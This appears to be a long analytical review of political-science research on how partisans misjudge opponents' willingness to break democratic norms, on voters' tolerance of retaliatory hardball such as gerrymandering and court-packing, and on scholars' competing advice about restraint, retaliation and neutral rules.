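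According to Druckman, the average partisan in the Braley team's research thought the other side's supporters would probably or definitely commit more than five of the seven breaches. The true figure was about 1.35. The people who expected the worst of their opponents were also the most willing to break norms themselves, even after Braley and colleagues controlled for how strongly people identified with their party, how extreme their policy views were, and how much they disliked the other side.

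Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, measured the same kind of error in two 2021 surveys of 1,223 and 977 people. Participants rated the importance of four principles from 0 to 100, including elections without fraud and government agencies that do not punish political opponents. Members of both parties averaged about 90. But Democrats guessed that the average Democrat would score 32 points higher than the average Republican in one survey and 39 points higher in the other. Republicans guessed that their own party would score 40 and 41 points higher. Strong partisans overestimated the gap by much more than weak ones.

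The error was about the same size in both parties, but it was more strongly linked to support for norm-breaking among Republicans. Pasek and colleagues asked people whether their own party should, for example, redraw districts for maximum gain even if that might be technically illegal. In both surveys, Republicans who thought worst of Democrats were more willing to approve such things. Among Democrats the link was absent in the first survey and weak in the second. Republicans had just lost the presidency and Congress, so they may have felt they had more at stake. The surveys can't separate that explanation from a lasting difference between the parties.

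A much larger survey, *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024), also found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated each other's support for breaking norms about equally, in some cases by four to five times. It covered 45,095 Americans between September 2022 and October 2023. Actual support was low. The most popular violation, censoring media that favour the other side, had 18.5 per cent support, and reducing the number of polling stations in the other party's areas had 8.4 per cent.

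None of these surveys can show whether believing that opponents would break norms makes people more willing to break them. As Pasek and colleagues note, people who already want to break a norm may believe their opponents would too because it gives them an excuse.

### Correcting the belief

Braley and colleagues tested for causation in two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people. They asked participants seven questions about the other party's commitment to democracy and, after each answer, told them what that party's supporters had said in the team's surveys. A control group received no feedback. The feedback made people less willing to subvert norms or vote for candidates who did, and warmer towards the other party. Druckman puts the drop in support for breaking norms at about 25 per cent.

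In *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025) repeated the experiment in Germany with few changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert norms averaged 0.25 in the control group and 0.19 among people who saw the correction. The standardised effect (Cohen's d) was 0.4, meaning that the difference was four-tenths of the typical spread in people's answers. That was 8 per cent larger than the American effect, which must therefore have been about 0.37. Effects of this size are respectable for a few minutes of reading. Because Germany has several parties, it is less clear there which of them a voter should count as the other side, so the result makes it less likely that the effect depends on a two-party system.

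The largest test came from a Stanford-led project that invited researchers and campaigners to submit treatments. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, chose 25 of the 252 entries and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Participants then rated their support for undemocratic practices, such as their party refusing to accept the results of elections it loses. Average support in the control group was 26.5 out of 100. The Braley team's correction lowered it by 5.76 points, more than any other treatment, and lowered support for partisan violence by 1.62 points. Only six of the 25 treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices.

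The same project helps to separate fear from dislike. Of its 25 treatments, 23 made people dislike the other party less, but the ones that did this best were often not the ones that reduced support for undemocratic practices. The correlation between the two effects across treatments was only 0.25, about half what academics and campaigners had forecast. Asking people to write about someone they liked in the other party reduced their animosity but increased their support for undemocratic practices. This pattern fits an assurance game, since people can like a rival party without trusting it.

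The effect of a correction also depends on which belief it addresses. In another treatment, participants guessed whether the other side would accept disasters, such as a large number of Covid deaths, to improve its chances at the next election, and then learned that the average opponent would not. This raised support for undemocratic practices, although it too showed that opponents were less ruthless than people had thought.

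### How long the effect lasts

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 of the participants again, including people assigned to ten of the most effective treatments. Among treatments that had worked at first, the average effect on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7 per cent of its original size. If the Braley team's correction faded at that rate, about 0.4 of its 5.76 points would have remained. The megastudy's main article reports that only one of ten initial effects on undemocratic practices or violence endured, but doesn't identify it, so the correction may have done better or worse than the average. The average effect on willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates faded less, with 42 per cent remaining.

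The effects of treatments meant to reduce partisan dislike fade in much the same way. *Why depolarization is hard* (Bownds, 2025) quotes an analysis of 77 such treatments, in which the average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale and decayed within two weeks.

In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), factual information made Republicans considerably more confident in American elections, with standardised effects of 0.6 to 0.8. The difference was still there two weeks later, after the 2024 election. People may find it easier to hold on to a belief about how elections run than to a set of survey figures about other people's opinions. The finding covers only part of the theory, which also requires that people then become less willing to break norms themselves.

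Voelkel and colleagues were looking for the causes of undemocratic attitudes and did not expect a single online session to change people for long. Even a brief effect can identify a cause. But if voters need constant reminders that their opponents are decent, those reminders have to compete with everything else the voters hear.

### When a correction meets contrary information

Druckman tested that competition in July 2022 with 1,384 partisans. One group answered questions about the other party and about themselves, with no correction. A second saw a table comparing their guesses with the other side's real answers. A third saw the table and a short warning that polls can be unreliable, as the 2020 election had shown. A fourth saw the table and real evidence pointing the other way, including research by Yale political scientists that found more than 95 per cent of the other party's supporters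 would vote for a candidate with anti-democratic positions.

| What participants saw | Support for undemocratic practices (0–100) | Support for partisan violence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| Correction alone | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| Correction and a warning about polls | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Correction and contrary evidence | 24.4 | 12.8 |

On its own, the correction cut support for undemocratic practices by about a third, more than in the megastudy. The warning about polls removed more than four-fifths of that reduction, and the contrary evidence removed nearly two-thirds. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (2023), Druckman concluded that corrections do not work where people also encounter competing information. A politician who wants to keep voters afraid could easily make either argument.

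Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, are even more sceptical. Drawing partly on a panel of 9,810 people, they judged the effects of corrections less robust and less consistent than other researchers had hoped. They also showed some participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than the participants had imagined. These participants came to think worse of their opponents but did not become more willing to support undemocratic practices.

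That result bears most directly on whether fear causes norm-breaking, because the other experiments all lowered fear. If people break norms because they expect their opponents to, bad news about those opponents should make them less scrupulous. One possible explanation is that most partisans already think so badly of their opponents that a little more bad news has no effect. Another is that corrections work for some reason other than reducing fear, for instance by reminding people that respectable citizens disapprove of cheating. Druckman found some evidence for this among Republicans. The correction lowered their support for undemocratic practices but did not significantly weaken the link between their own attitudes and their beliefs about Democrats, and Druckman suggests it may have worked through norms instead.

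Tests outside the United States have also given mixed results. Bordeleau's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices*, examined the theory in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which are less polarised than the United States and have several parties. Misperceptions of opponents did not substantively explain support for undemocratic practices in any of the three, and the results varied with the kind of practice. Bordeleau used a broader list of practices than earlier researchers, which may account for part of the difference from Germany. The German replication also addressed a narrower question, whether correcting misperceptions shifts people's answers. A correction can do that even where misperceptions explain little of why some people support undemocratic practices and others don't.

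Other researchers have reproduced the Braley team's immediate effect three times, in the megastudy, in Druckman's experiment and in Germany. We can be fairly confident that telling partisans the truth about their opponents makes them more restrained for a short time, at least when no one contradicts it. It is much less certain whether their exaggerated fears had made them less restrained in the first place.

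### Voters and leaders

Corrections tell people about the other party's voters, but it is mostly politicians who play constitutional hardball. Holliday and colleagues looked at whether members of the House of Representatives who had voted to overturn the 2020 election, or had publicly denied its result, came from districts whose voters wanted this. People in those districts were no more likely than others to say that party loyalty should come before election rules and the Constitution. They conclude that leaders can break democratic norms without public support. So learning that the other party's supporters dislike cheating tells a voter rather little about what its leaders will do.

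In Pasek and colleagues' surveys, people expected the other party's members of Congress to value democratic principles less than its ordinary voters did. Republicans guessed that the average Democratic member would rate the principles at about 42 out of 100, and Democrats guessed 46 for the average Republican member. Pasek and colleagues did not survey members of Congress, so their research can't show whether this suspicion was exaggerated.

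In 2023 some of the same researchers published an experiment with American state legislators, who also badly misjudged the other party's voters. Legislators who saw accurate figures expressed less support for undemocratic practices. This is encouraging because legislators can act on their attitudes. But the figures were again about voters, and a legislator deciding whether to redraw a map or abolish the filibuster needs to predict what other politicians will do.

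If the other party's leaders really are breaking norms, a reassuring message about its voters could mislead people even though every figure in it is correct. Democrats raised this objection with Braley and colleagues, saying it made no sense to reassure Republicans when Republicans were the ones breaking norms. One participant complained to the university's ethics board that the researchers were spreading Republican propaganda by showing that ordinary Republicans were more committed to democratic norms than Democrats thought.

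They reply that Republican voters believe Democrats are the ones subverting democracy, because Trump has since 2016 accused Democrats of stealing elections. Republicans who think so have little reason to punish Trump for breaking norms himself. Lowering their fear should make them more willing to hold him to account, even if the accusations that caused the fear were baseless. They also recommend backing reassurances with third-party guarantees or with gestures that require a sacrifice, like the concessions states use to reassure one another.

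This answer is convincing when a party's voters fear an imaginary threat. It is less convincing when the threat is real, because those voters fear leaders and the correction does not address that fear. Even then, the correction makes people less willing to ban rallies or support violence, and they can still vote and sue. Misplaced trust would do more harm if it led a party to give up a lawful defence, such as a matching district map.

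The other weak point is what voters do when their own leaders cheat. In the megastudy's control group, average support for undemocratic practices was 26.5 out of 100, but average willingness to vote for a candidate of one's own party who had engaged in them was 52.5. Druckman's contrary evidence, which was true, made the same point. So people are partly right to believe that the other side's voters would let their leaders get away with a great deal. Mutual restraint holds only if each side expects the other's voters to punish their own leaders, and disapproval in a survey is a poor guide to whether they will.

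Leaders can do some of the reassuring themselves. One of the megastudy's treatments was a film in which the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah in 2020 both promised to honour the result. The film modestly lowered support for undemocratic practices, by 2.17 points, and for violence, by 2.00 points.

Leaders may also have less power to spread fear than the theory assumes. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (2026) reports experiments in the United States and Poland in which politicians justified undemocratic acts as a defence of democracy. Respondents tolerated these acts more when their own party was responsible, but the justifications made little difference. Even in Poland, where the researchers made sure that people paid attention to them, the justifications raised support only slightly, and only among the party's own followers. But a single message in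 an experiment is much weaker than years of warnings from a trusted leader, and people may have absorbed the argument long before the experiment.

### Fear of a permanent majority

None of these experiments told people that the other party was about to win permanently. Several of the seven breaches, such as cutting polling stations, can entrench a party, but the questions were about whether opponents would do such things, not how long the damage would last. In the assurance game, the correction raises p, the estimated chance that the rival will hold back. Fear of a permanent majority raises L, the loss from being struck, and no experiment described here varied L.

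The nearest test is a treatment in the megastudy that had participants read that their own party was dominating American politics and would do so for the foreseeable future. This increased their support for undemocratic practices, though it should have made them more restrained if people support norm-breaking because they fear permanent defeat. It did not reduce their dislike of the other party.

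The repeated game suggests one explanation, that confidence of staying in power can tempt a party to break norms as much as fear does. Consistent with this, *It's Not Just Trump* (2024) found that Americans of both parties support violations of liberal democratic norms more under their own president. The paper suggests that a president's supporters may grow frustrated with whatever blocks the president's programme, including the Senate filibuster, and want to remove it. Impatience, like confidence, would then be as much a cause of norm-breaking as fear.

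But the megastudy result is too weak to show that confidence is the cause. Four of its 25 treatments raised support for undemocratic practices, but Voelkel and colleagues found that the increases came from different political groups in different treatments, so they doubted that a single mechanism explained them. Telling people that their party is dominant may also remind them how much they have to lose.

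Another treatment frightened participants with scenes of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had broken down, followed by pictures of the attack on the US Capitol. It lowered support for undemocratic practices by 4.74 points, almost as much as the Braley team's correction, but raised support for partisan violence by 2.29 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. Fear can therefore make people more careful about norms when they fear the collapse of the system rather than a victory for the other side.

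A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could tell everyone that the other party is likely to win, then tell half that it could lose again in four years and half that it would be able to change the rules to stay in power. They could then ask both groups which norms their own party should break to prevent that win. Researchers could also separately vary whether the lasting majority came from popularity or from rigged rules, to see whether voters care about the difference.

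## Experiments on retaliation: what voters accept once the other side has acted

In the experiments on fear, researchers changed what people expected the other side to do. Other researchers have studied retaliation by telling people that the other side has already broken a norm, then asking what a party may do in reply. These experiments also help in judging preemptive hardball, because a party that strikes first asks voters to treat a forecast as if it had already come true.

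### The effect of an earlier breach

Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, gave 1,500 Americans four short accounts of a politician or party breaking a norm. For each account, a randomly chosen half also learned that the rival side had broken a norm earlier. For example, everyone read that a governing party had redrawn districts to win more seats, and half also read that the other party had done so in a previous term. The accounts named no parties, because real names might have reminded people of real grievances, such as the treatment of Merrick Garland. The table shows the percentage who called each act somewhat or very justified, and the percentage who called it somewhat or very democratic.

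| Act | Justified, no earlier breach | Justified, after rival's breach | Democratic, no earlier breach | Democratic, after rival's breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing districts for party gain | 24 | 37 | 29 | 36 |
| Packing the courts | 31 | 38 | 36 | 40 |
| Ignoring court rulings | 24 | 32 | 31 | 34 |

The fourth account described a governor who banned the other side's rallies. The share of respondents who thought the ban was justified was about four percentage points higher when the other side had imposed a ban first.

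Even after a rival's breach, most people did not think redrawing districts, packing courts or ignoring rulings was justified. The rise in the "democratic" columns is smaller but more surprising, since a rival's misconduct does not change what democratic principles permit. Lupu and colleagues suggest that people may see retaliation as a deterrent or a way to restore balance. Or people may have only vague ideas about what is democratic, and conclude that something both parties do must be normal. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

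In *When they go low, we kick them*, an experiment with 3,810 people in the United Kingdom, Janssen and Kern found that those who had read about a breach by their opponents were about twice as likely as others to support breaches by the party they preferred. A later paper of the same title reports the same result for 4,040 people in England and 4,084 in the United States. Many of the participants who explained their answers called a matching breach morally necessary to restore fairness and protect democracy. If few people supported a breach to begin with, most could still oppose it after support doubled.

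Janssen and Kern expected the most hostile partisans to be the most eager to retaliate, but hostility made no difference in either paper. This is consistent with the megastudy, in which reducing people's dislike of the other party did little to increase their respect for democratic rules.

### People without a party

Lupu and colleagues examined whether retaliation appeals only to partisans. In their American sample, Independents started out stricter than Democrats and Republicans about court-packing and banning rallies, but their views changed more when they learned of the rival's earlier breach. They became 13 points more likely to call court-packing justified, while partisans' views did not change significantly. The two groups shifted about equally on gerrymandering. The sample included only about 400 Independents, around 200 for each version, so the 13-point figure has a margin of error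 of roughly nine points either way. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that voters outside the parties will hold both sides to the rules.

Lupu and colleagues ran similar experiments in Colombia (1,016 people) and Peru (1,002), where few people identify with any party, and found weaker effects. These experiments left out the gerrymandering account. In Colombia, a rival's earlier breach made non-partisans see court-packing as more justified and more democratic, and ignoring court rulings as more justified. In Peru, the only significant effect was that ignoring rulings seemed more democratic. The ban on rallies produced no significant effect in either country. Lupu and colleagues suspect that the argument is less familiar in places without two lasting parties, because it is less clear there who "the other side" is.

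Many Latin Americans accept retaliation in principle. In 2023 surveys of 15 countries, the share who agreed that politicians they support may act "at the margin of the law" if the other side does ranged from 28 per cent in Colombia to 60 per cent in El Salvador, with majorities in seven countries. About as many people accepted such acts as a way to deliver on promises. The Spanish phrase, *al margen de la ley*, can also mean outside the law altogether, which makes the answers harder to interpret. But in later online surveys, fewer people agreed when the question said "outside" the law, so respondents do seem to have distinguished the two.

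### When politicians supply the excuse themselves

Politicians gained much less from claiming to defend democracy in the American and Polish experiments in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, which had 5,008 participants in all. In the American experiment, 3,008 people read a mock news report just before the 2024 election about a state bill that would let the secretary of state appoint special election commissioners in any county suspected of fraud, and order new elections. In some versions, the party behind the bill said it was necessary to prevent fraud by the other party, which is close to a claim of preemptive hardball. This claim raised support by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not distinguishable from zero. Support was 0.10 higher when the reader's own party had passed the bill.

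In the Polish experiment, about a government's control of the media, blaming the rival party raised support by 0.04, and by 0.08 among the governing party's own supporters. By comparison, in Lupu and colleagues' experiment, an earlier gerrymander by the rival raised the "justified" rating by 0.37 on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiments differ in several other ways, so they don't establish that voters accept a real breach as an excuse but dismiss an alleged threat. Lupu and colleagues' participants read a sentence or two that nobody contradicted, while the American news report also quoted a senator from the other party and a non-partisan organisation, who both attacked the bill. Afterwards only 59 per cent of its readers could pick out the party's stated reason from three options. The questions also differed, which matters because a person can think an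 act justified without wanting to support it.

Lupu and colleagues asked about a governor who ignored court rulings. The share who thought the governor justified rose from 24 to 32 per cent when the governor alleged that the other party had packed the courts. Respondents had only the governor's word for this, and ignoring rulings is not a reply in kind. The result is slight evidence that voters need neither proof nor a matching offence, as long as nobody disputes the story. I suspect that the rebuttals explain much of the gap between the experiments, because contrary information also weakened Druckman's corrections of partisan misperceptions.

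### Polish voters after 2023

Most research in this field asks about hypothetical acts by hypothetical politicians, according to *Democratic transgressions embedded in reality*. The Poles who voted for Donald Tusk's coalition in October 2023 had real grievances after eight years of PiS government. *No Need for Revenge*, by Frederiksen, Willer and Petersen, surveyed the same voters before the election and twice afterwards. Among Tusk's supporters, approval of undemocratic acts, such as ignoring unfavourable Supreme Court rulings or refusing to concede an election, fell from 0.40 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Winning did not make them want to retaliate against PiS in kind.

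Frederiksen and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 1,051 and 1,553 government supporters. Some read a news item, compiled from real reports, in which Tusk promised to stay within the law. Others read about the abrupt dismissal of state media chiefs and concerns that the government was overstepping the law. Some also read a reminder that PiS had manipulated procedures to control the media and had illegally appointed judges.

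The participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the government should break the law if necessary to reform state media, and that it should try to replace all 15 members of the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists. Reading about the harsh approach typically raised agreement by 0.3 to 0.5 points. In the first experiment, the reminder alone had a similar effect, and combining the two had no larger effect than either alone. Not every difference was statistically significant, but the sizes were similar in both experiments. Even voters who had chosen a government that promised to restore the rule of law averaged near the middle of the scale on packing the Tribunal.

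Frederiksen and colleagues expected to find that a desire for revenge explained these effects, but did not. Neither the harsh approach nor the reminder made Tusk's supporters angrier about PiS, and the angriest were no more willing to break the law. Fear did not explain the effects either. Tusk's supporters who thought PiS voters especially undemocratic were no more willing to pack the Tribunal than those who thought better of them, which fits poorly with the subversion dilemma. The effects were largest among people who started with middling views on democratic rules, and very small among committed democrats. Frederiksen and colleagues tentatively conclude that voters with no firm view were following their leaders.

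If so, a rival's record of breaches may do little to make voters want retaliation until a leader proposes it. Tusk's supporters were also about as satisfied with the careful approach as with the harsh one, so the government would have lost little support among them by being cautious.

### Leaders who restrain their own side

American leaders may lose more support by showing restraint. *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball* describes several experiments in which party leaders reduced their own supporters' appetite for hardball by speaking against it. But these supporters then became less likely to vote or help in other ways when politicians gave up hardball and compromised with the other party. The other party's voters did not make up the loss, and if anything became more active against those politicians.

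The difference from Poland may be that Tusk's careful approach still promised to reform the state media, only lawfully, whereas the American politicians gave ground to their opponents. The primary defeats of Indiana Republicans who had opposed a new map are consistent with a penalty for restraint, though Trump's promise to back their challengers may be enough to explain them. The experiments also involve only one side restraining itself, whereas in the megastudy's film about Utah both candidates promised to honour the result, so neither party's voters had reason to think that their own side was giving something away.

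### Before and after Texas acted

Polls on the 2025 Texas redistricting allow a comparison with opinion outside an experiment. In early August, while the new map was still a proposal, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,116 Americans about responding to one gerrymander with another. It asked the same questions from 22 to 24 August, after the Texas legislature had passed the map. The table gives percentages from both polls.

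| Opinion | Early August | Late August |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who would support their state adding Democratic districts to counter Texas | 40 | 53 |
| Republicans who would support their state adding Republican districts to counter California | 33 | 40 |
| All adults who call retaliatory redistricting fair | 23 | 37 |
| Democrats who call retaliatory redistricting fair | 27 | 50 |
| Republicans who call redistricting for party gain unfair | 72 | 57 |

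The comparison is more useful because the first poll asked people to suppose that the breach would happen. Its question, given in YouGov's *Gerrymandering* (2025), began "If Texas redraws its districts". Democrats in that poll split 40 to 39 over whether their own state should respond. Three weeks later, after the legislature had passed the map, they favoured a response by 53 to 32.

Democratic voters may also have been following Gavin Newsom and other Democratic governors, who were arguing for retaliation in those weeks, as Tusk's voters seem to have followed Tusk. The rise among Republicans is small enough to be sampling error, since each poll included only about 300 of them. In the last row of the table, fewer Republicans thought gerrymandering unfair once their own party had done it. This was not a response to Democratic gerrymandering, because no Democratic state had yet changed its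 map.

California's plan was a response to Texas, yet 40 per cent of Republicans were willing to retaliate against it. If each side counts only the other's moves as breaches, voters who believe in proportionate retaliation can keep supporting further rounds.

By May 2026, after many more redraws, YouGov (2026) found that 37 per cent of Americans thought retaliatory redistricting was justified and 27 per cent did not. In the same poll, 51 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans thought it was justified, according to *Democrat Voters Support ‘Retaliatory’ Gerrymandering* (2026) from NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site. Two weeks earlier, in another YouGov (2026) poll, 71 per cent said that states should not be allowed to draw districts to favour a party, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. The two results are compatible, since people can want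 a practice banned and still want their side to use it while it is legal.

Responses also depend heavily on the choices a pollster offers. Hood and McKee (2026), in *Public Opinion Toward Redistricting*, described the Texas and California plans and included the option that neither party should be allowed to redraw maps mid-decade for advantage. About 52 per cent chose that answer, while 18 per cent said that if one party did this the other should do the same, and 7 per cent said the other party should not respond in kind. For many people, then, retaliation seems to be a second choice behind a rule that binds both parties.

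Voters are less willing to accept redistricting that doesn't respond to a move by the other side, even when it benefits their own party. For *Gerrymandering is unpopular with Florida voters*, Smith (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 registered Florida voters in April 2026. Each read one of five randomly assigned statements before giving their views on mid-decade redistricting. Republicans opposed it in the abstract, and hearing that Governor DeSantis was pursuing it in Florida raised their support by only 15 points. Support among independents rarely exceeded 15 per cent, whichever statement they read.

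Actual votes have followed a similar pattern. Voters in California, Virginia and Maryland approved measures that let Democrats respond to Republican maps. Missouri's voters, who usually favour Republicans, rejected a Republican map that the state had adopted before any Democratic state had changed its own. These four votes are weak evidence, especially since the three states that approved measures lean Democratic and Missouri voted in a very good year for Democrats.

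### What this means for striking first

The retaliation experiments describe breaches that have already happened, so they don't measure how readily voters would excuse hardball in response to a predicted breach. YouGov's August polls come closest to measuring this, and they suggest that people excuse it less readily than retaliation for an actual breach, even when they are asked to assume the predicted breach will happen. In practice, a politician who proposes preemptive hardball also has to persuade voters that the rival will act.

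In Lupu and colleagues' experiment, a rival's gerrymander raised the share of respondents who thought a gerrymander justified from 24 to 37 per cent. If voters discount that excuse in proportion to their doubt that the rival will act, a rival they think 50 per cent likely to gerrymander would raise the share by half as much, to about 30 per cent. No experiment has tested whether people reason this way.

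The Braley team found, however, that many partisans greatly overestimate the other side's readiness to break norms, so they do not start at 50 per cent. They may treat a predicted breach almost like one that has already happened. These exaggerated expectations matter most for preemptive hardball, since a party that retaliates can point to what its rival did. A party that wants to strike first therefore has a reason to tell its voters that the other side's breach is certain, whatever it privately believes.

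Politicians often avoid the difficulty by citing something from the past, as Republicans did with Joe Biden's 1992 speech when they refused to consider Merrick Garland. Trump has less to cite on the filibuster, because Democrats have never abolished it for ordinary bills.

Virginia's Democrats wrote their constitutional amendment to allow a redraw only after another state had redrawn its map, so the fear that one might do so was not enough. Even with that condition, and with several Republican maps already adopted, voters approved the amendment only narrowly.

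## Scholars' advice: restraint, retaliation or neutral rules

Voters may excuse a party that answers a breach in kind, but scholars disagree about whether it should. Some advise restraint, some advise retaliating in rare circumstances, and some advise handing the disputed power to a neutral body or rule.

### The case for restraint

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the Harvard political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt urged Democrats not to copy Republican tactics. They expected ruthless opposition to scare off moderate voters and unite a governing party that might otherwise split. Even if retaliation succeeded, they argued, it would destroy the norms of restraint it was meant to defend, which protect whoever is out of office.

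*Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies* (Capoccia 2026) cites the political scientist Laura Gamboa's finding from Latin America that radical strategies, which attack a government's legitimacy rather than its policies, often backfire. Opponents of Colombia's president Álvaro Uribe worked through Congress and the courts, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let him seek a third term. Venezuela's opposition tried a coup and an election boycott, and Hugo Chávez came out stronger. But Colombia's court was still independent enough to rule against the president, so restraint offers less to a party whose opponents already control the courts.

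One-sided restraint also rewards whoever breaks a norm first. In the deterrence model, a norm survives only while each side expects the other to punish a breach, so a party that rules out retaliation gives its rival one less reason to respect the norm. Belkin argues in *Court Expansion and the Restoration of Democracy* that neither elections, nor preserving norms, nor modest reform can remove what he sees as the main threat, Republican radicalism. *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball* argues that hardball in democracy's defence may work better than restraint because voters penalise leaders who compromise.

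Levitsky and Ziblatt wanted vigorous opposition through Congress, the courts and elections, and in *Tyranny of the Minority* (2023) they called for ending the filibuster and limiting justices' terms. They objected to breaking norms for party advantage, not to changing rules openly. But ending the filibuster by a simple majority would still be hardball, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

### When breaking a norm might protect democracy

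Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, accepts much of the case for restraint. In a 2020 article for Project Syndicate, he wrote that answering violations with more rule-breaking generally speeds up the erosion of the whole system. But he thought the United States showed that, in exceptional cases, a democracy can be saved only by breaking rules in return.

Bateman, in *Democracy-Reinforcing Hardball* (2026), examines when hardball could strengthen democracy. He defines hardball as pursuing legal and constitutional changes meant to bias outcomes towards one party, and judges it by whether it helps stabilise democracy over the long term. He also points out that forbidding hardball makes many reforms proposed by opponents of democratic decline less feasible. His three cases come from the United States after Reconstruction, early twentieth-century Britain and the French Fourth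 Republic.

Well-known episodes from those periods show how much the outcome can vary:

- In 1890 the US House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections in the South, where Democrats were driving Black voters from the polls. Senate Republicans considered changing the rules to defeat a filibuster, but set the bill aside in January 1891, partly because some of them cared more about silver coinage. Southern states went on to disenfranchise most Black voters.
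- In Britain, the House of Lords rejected the Liberal government's budget in 1909. After two general elections, the government threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers, and in 1911 the Lords accepted a law that replaced their veto over most bills with a power to delay them. Every later government could use the same law.
- In 1951 France's centre parties changed the electoral law so that allied lists winning a majority in a department took all its seats. The Communists, who had no allies, won about a quarter of the vote and a sixth of the seats. The centre stayed in office, but the republic collapsed seven years later over the war in Algeria.

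In *Nate's 3 rules for constitutional hardball*, the election forecaster Nate Silver (2026) asks whether a plan is principled, creates a stable equilibrium and is acceptable to voters. This test separates these cases fairly well. The British threat did well on all three counts, while the French law helped the parties that wrote it and did not create a stable equilibrium.

Any exception for emergencies has the same weakness, which is that each party decides for itself whether it is in one. The same year that Müller saw an exception on one side, Michael Anton published a book on behalf of the other, declaring America at "the Point of No Return". Capoccia explains why such disputes are so hard to settle. Defenders of democracy have more ways to stop a dangerous rival early on, when they cannot be sure that it is dangerous, than they do once they are sure.

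Capoccia suggests that outside information can help, such as a close parallel abroad or a journalist's exposure of what a party says in private. This is a better standard than a party's own forecast, but not a safe one, since Capoccia notes that false information can also rally people if they find it credible.

### Opposition strategies across countries

In *Opposition and Resilience Strategies against Democratic Backsliding*, Somer and McCoy (2026) identified 25 countries since the 1990s in which elected governments had gradually eroded democracy. Only Sri Lanka had regained its earlier level of democracy and kept it for five years. Six others had improved and then begun to decline again.

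Somer and McCoy classify constitutional hardball as an "extraordinary" method, along with impeachment and government shutdowns, and would reserve it for an imminent threat. Ordinary methods, such as court challenges and votes in parliament, work best early on. They warn that retaliating in kind often helps the government it is meant to stop, unless the opposition ties it to goals that most of the public shares.

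Serbia and Moldova illustrate the difference. Serbian opposition parties boycotted parliament in 2019 and the general election in 2020, which left the ruling party almost unopposed. In Moldova in 2009, the opposition stayed in parliament and used its votes to block the choice of a president, forcing an early election that it won. Both oppositions pushed their legal rights to the limit, but Moldova's did so to put the dispute back to the voters.

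Somer and McCoy also tell parties that have defeated such a government not to dismantle its system by legally doubtful means, and cite Poland and present-day Moldova as warnings. Only one of their 25 cases ended in full recovery, so no strategy has much of a record of success, and they advise readers to copy successful practices rather than whole countries. All 25 governments had already begun to do damage, so the study cannot show how often a rival that only looked dangerous would have turned out to be harmless, which a party thinking of striking first needs to know.

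### Has one party played more hardball?

Retaliation also requires some agreement about who broke the norms. Fishkin and Pozen argued in 2018 that both American parties had played hardball since the mid-1990s, but that Republicans had done so more often and more intensely. They attributed the gap to differences in the parties' voters, donors, and views of government and the Constitution. A party that wants a smaller federal government, for example, has less to lose from a shutdown. Many Republicans also believed they were restoring a Constitution that others had abandoned, so they could see breaking with custom as loyalty to it.

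The law professor David Bernstein replied that nobody can measure such things objectively. He argued that every shutdown needs two sides that refuse to agree, and he gave examples of Democratic hardball, above all President Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. Fishkin and Pozen, in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (2019), answered that he had confused reciprocity with symmetry, since both sides can play hardball while one plays it harder. They pointed out that the Iran agreement was not legally binding, which was also why Trump could leave it so easily, and that earlier presidents had made many such agreements without Congress.

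For shutdowns, they proposed asking who was demanding a change to existing spending. In the winter of 2018–19, House Democrats repeatedly passed bills to reopen the government on existing terms, while Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a border wall. Before the shutdown, he had said he was "proud to shut down the government".

The same test gives a different result for the shutdown of autumn 2025. Republicans offered to extend existing spending, but Senate Democrats refused to pass the extension without a renewal of health insurance subsidies. Democrats could reply that the subsidies were about to expire and that the administration was withholding money Congress had approved. The test can still count against either party, which makes it more objective than Bernstein thought possible.

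Fishkin and Pozen predicted that Democrats would become more aggressive without catching up with Republicans. The number of new maps in 2025 and 2026 fits this prediction, although courts and independent commissions held Democrats back at least as much as reluctance did. They also allowed that the pattern might reverse over a longer period, as the party that felt it had lost one round played harder in the next. Even a correct count of past breaches can therefore encourage new ones, by leading one side to believe it is owed something.

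### Hardball and "beanball"

Counting breaches also gives each one equal weight. Shugerman (2019), in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, agrees that Republicans have played harder but thinks the word "hardball" obscures the worst tactics. In baseball, a pitcher may legally throw close to a batter to intimidate him, but a beanball, thrown to injure him, breaks the rules. Shugerman uses "beanball" for tactics that are fundamentally antidemocratic because they try to exclude opponents or their voters from the contest. Examples include restrictive voting laws, extreme gerrymandering and partisan abuse of the Justice Department.

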